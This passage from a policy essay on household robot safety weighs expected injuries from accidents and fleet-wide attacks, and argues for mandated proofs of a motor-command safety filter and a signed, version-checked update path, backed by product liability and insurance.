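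The risk of an attack changes this calculation. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that somebody takes over the whole fleet and injures 200 people, which adds an average of 10 injuries a year. The unproved robots then prevent only 17 injuries a year on balance, so a year's delay results in 17 more injuries. If the proofs also prevent the attack, they prevent 12 injuries a year and make up for the delay in 17 months.

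The attack probability is a guess, and even ordinary accidents are poorly documented. A contractor that studies machinery accidents for the Commission found that national records are inconsistent, and it could not use the European injury database, which would have added accidents outside work. Governments therefore cannot yet show whether tested robots prevent more injuries in homes than they cause.

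### Proof for a few parts, with liability for the rest

A law requiring a proof for the whole robot would in practice be a ban, because nobody can specify every harm or verify a large learned policy. A requirement limited to two parts seems much more reasonable.

The first part is the safety filter. A manufacturer would have to prove that every command to the motors passes through the filter, that no other program can alter the filter, and that the filter keeps the robot within published limits on speed, force or distance. The regulator would choose the form of the specification, so that a manufacturer could not qualify by proving a limit too high to protect anyone, such as 100 metres per second. The manufacturer would list the proof's assumptions about sensors, brakes and people, and support them with tests. For walking humanoids, the regulator would first have to decide which kind of stop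 the filter may rely on.

The second part is the update path. The specification has to require that the robot install only software that the maker has signed and that is no older than the current version. Without the version requirement, an attacker could install a genuine old version with a known flaw, because its signature would still be valid. The program that checks these two conditions can be small, and it protects everything else on the robot, including the filter.

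Both requirements let the manufacturer retrain the policy every week. They directly address the shared flaws that make an attack on a fleet so dangerous, and they cost far less than verifying all the software. They would not prevent a robot from serving scalding tea or overlooking a child its sensors cannot see.

For harms like these, liability may work better than proof. A new European directive on product liability, which covers products marketed after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the injured person to show. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to look for hazards that no regulator has listed. A manufacturer that has a proof with explicit assumptions can also use it to work out which assumption failed.

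Insurance can spread the cost of accidents, but it works poorly when a shared flaw can cause many of them at once. If each of 1,000 robots independently has a 1% chance of injuring someone in a year, the insurer can expect about 10 claims and will usually get between 4 and 16. If the whole risk comes from one flaw that an attacker has a 1% chance of exploiting, the average is still 10, but the insurer gets either no claims or 1,000. Neither a small insurer nor a small robot maker could pay 1,000 claims. Insurers would therefore have good reason to offer lower premiums to makers with a proved update path, and some might refuse to cover fleets without one. That would encourage makers to use proof without a law, but only for robots whose owners or makers have to be insured.
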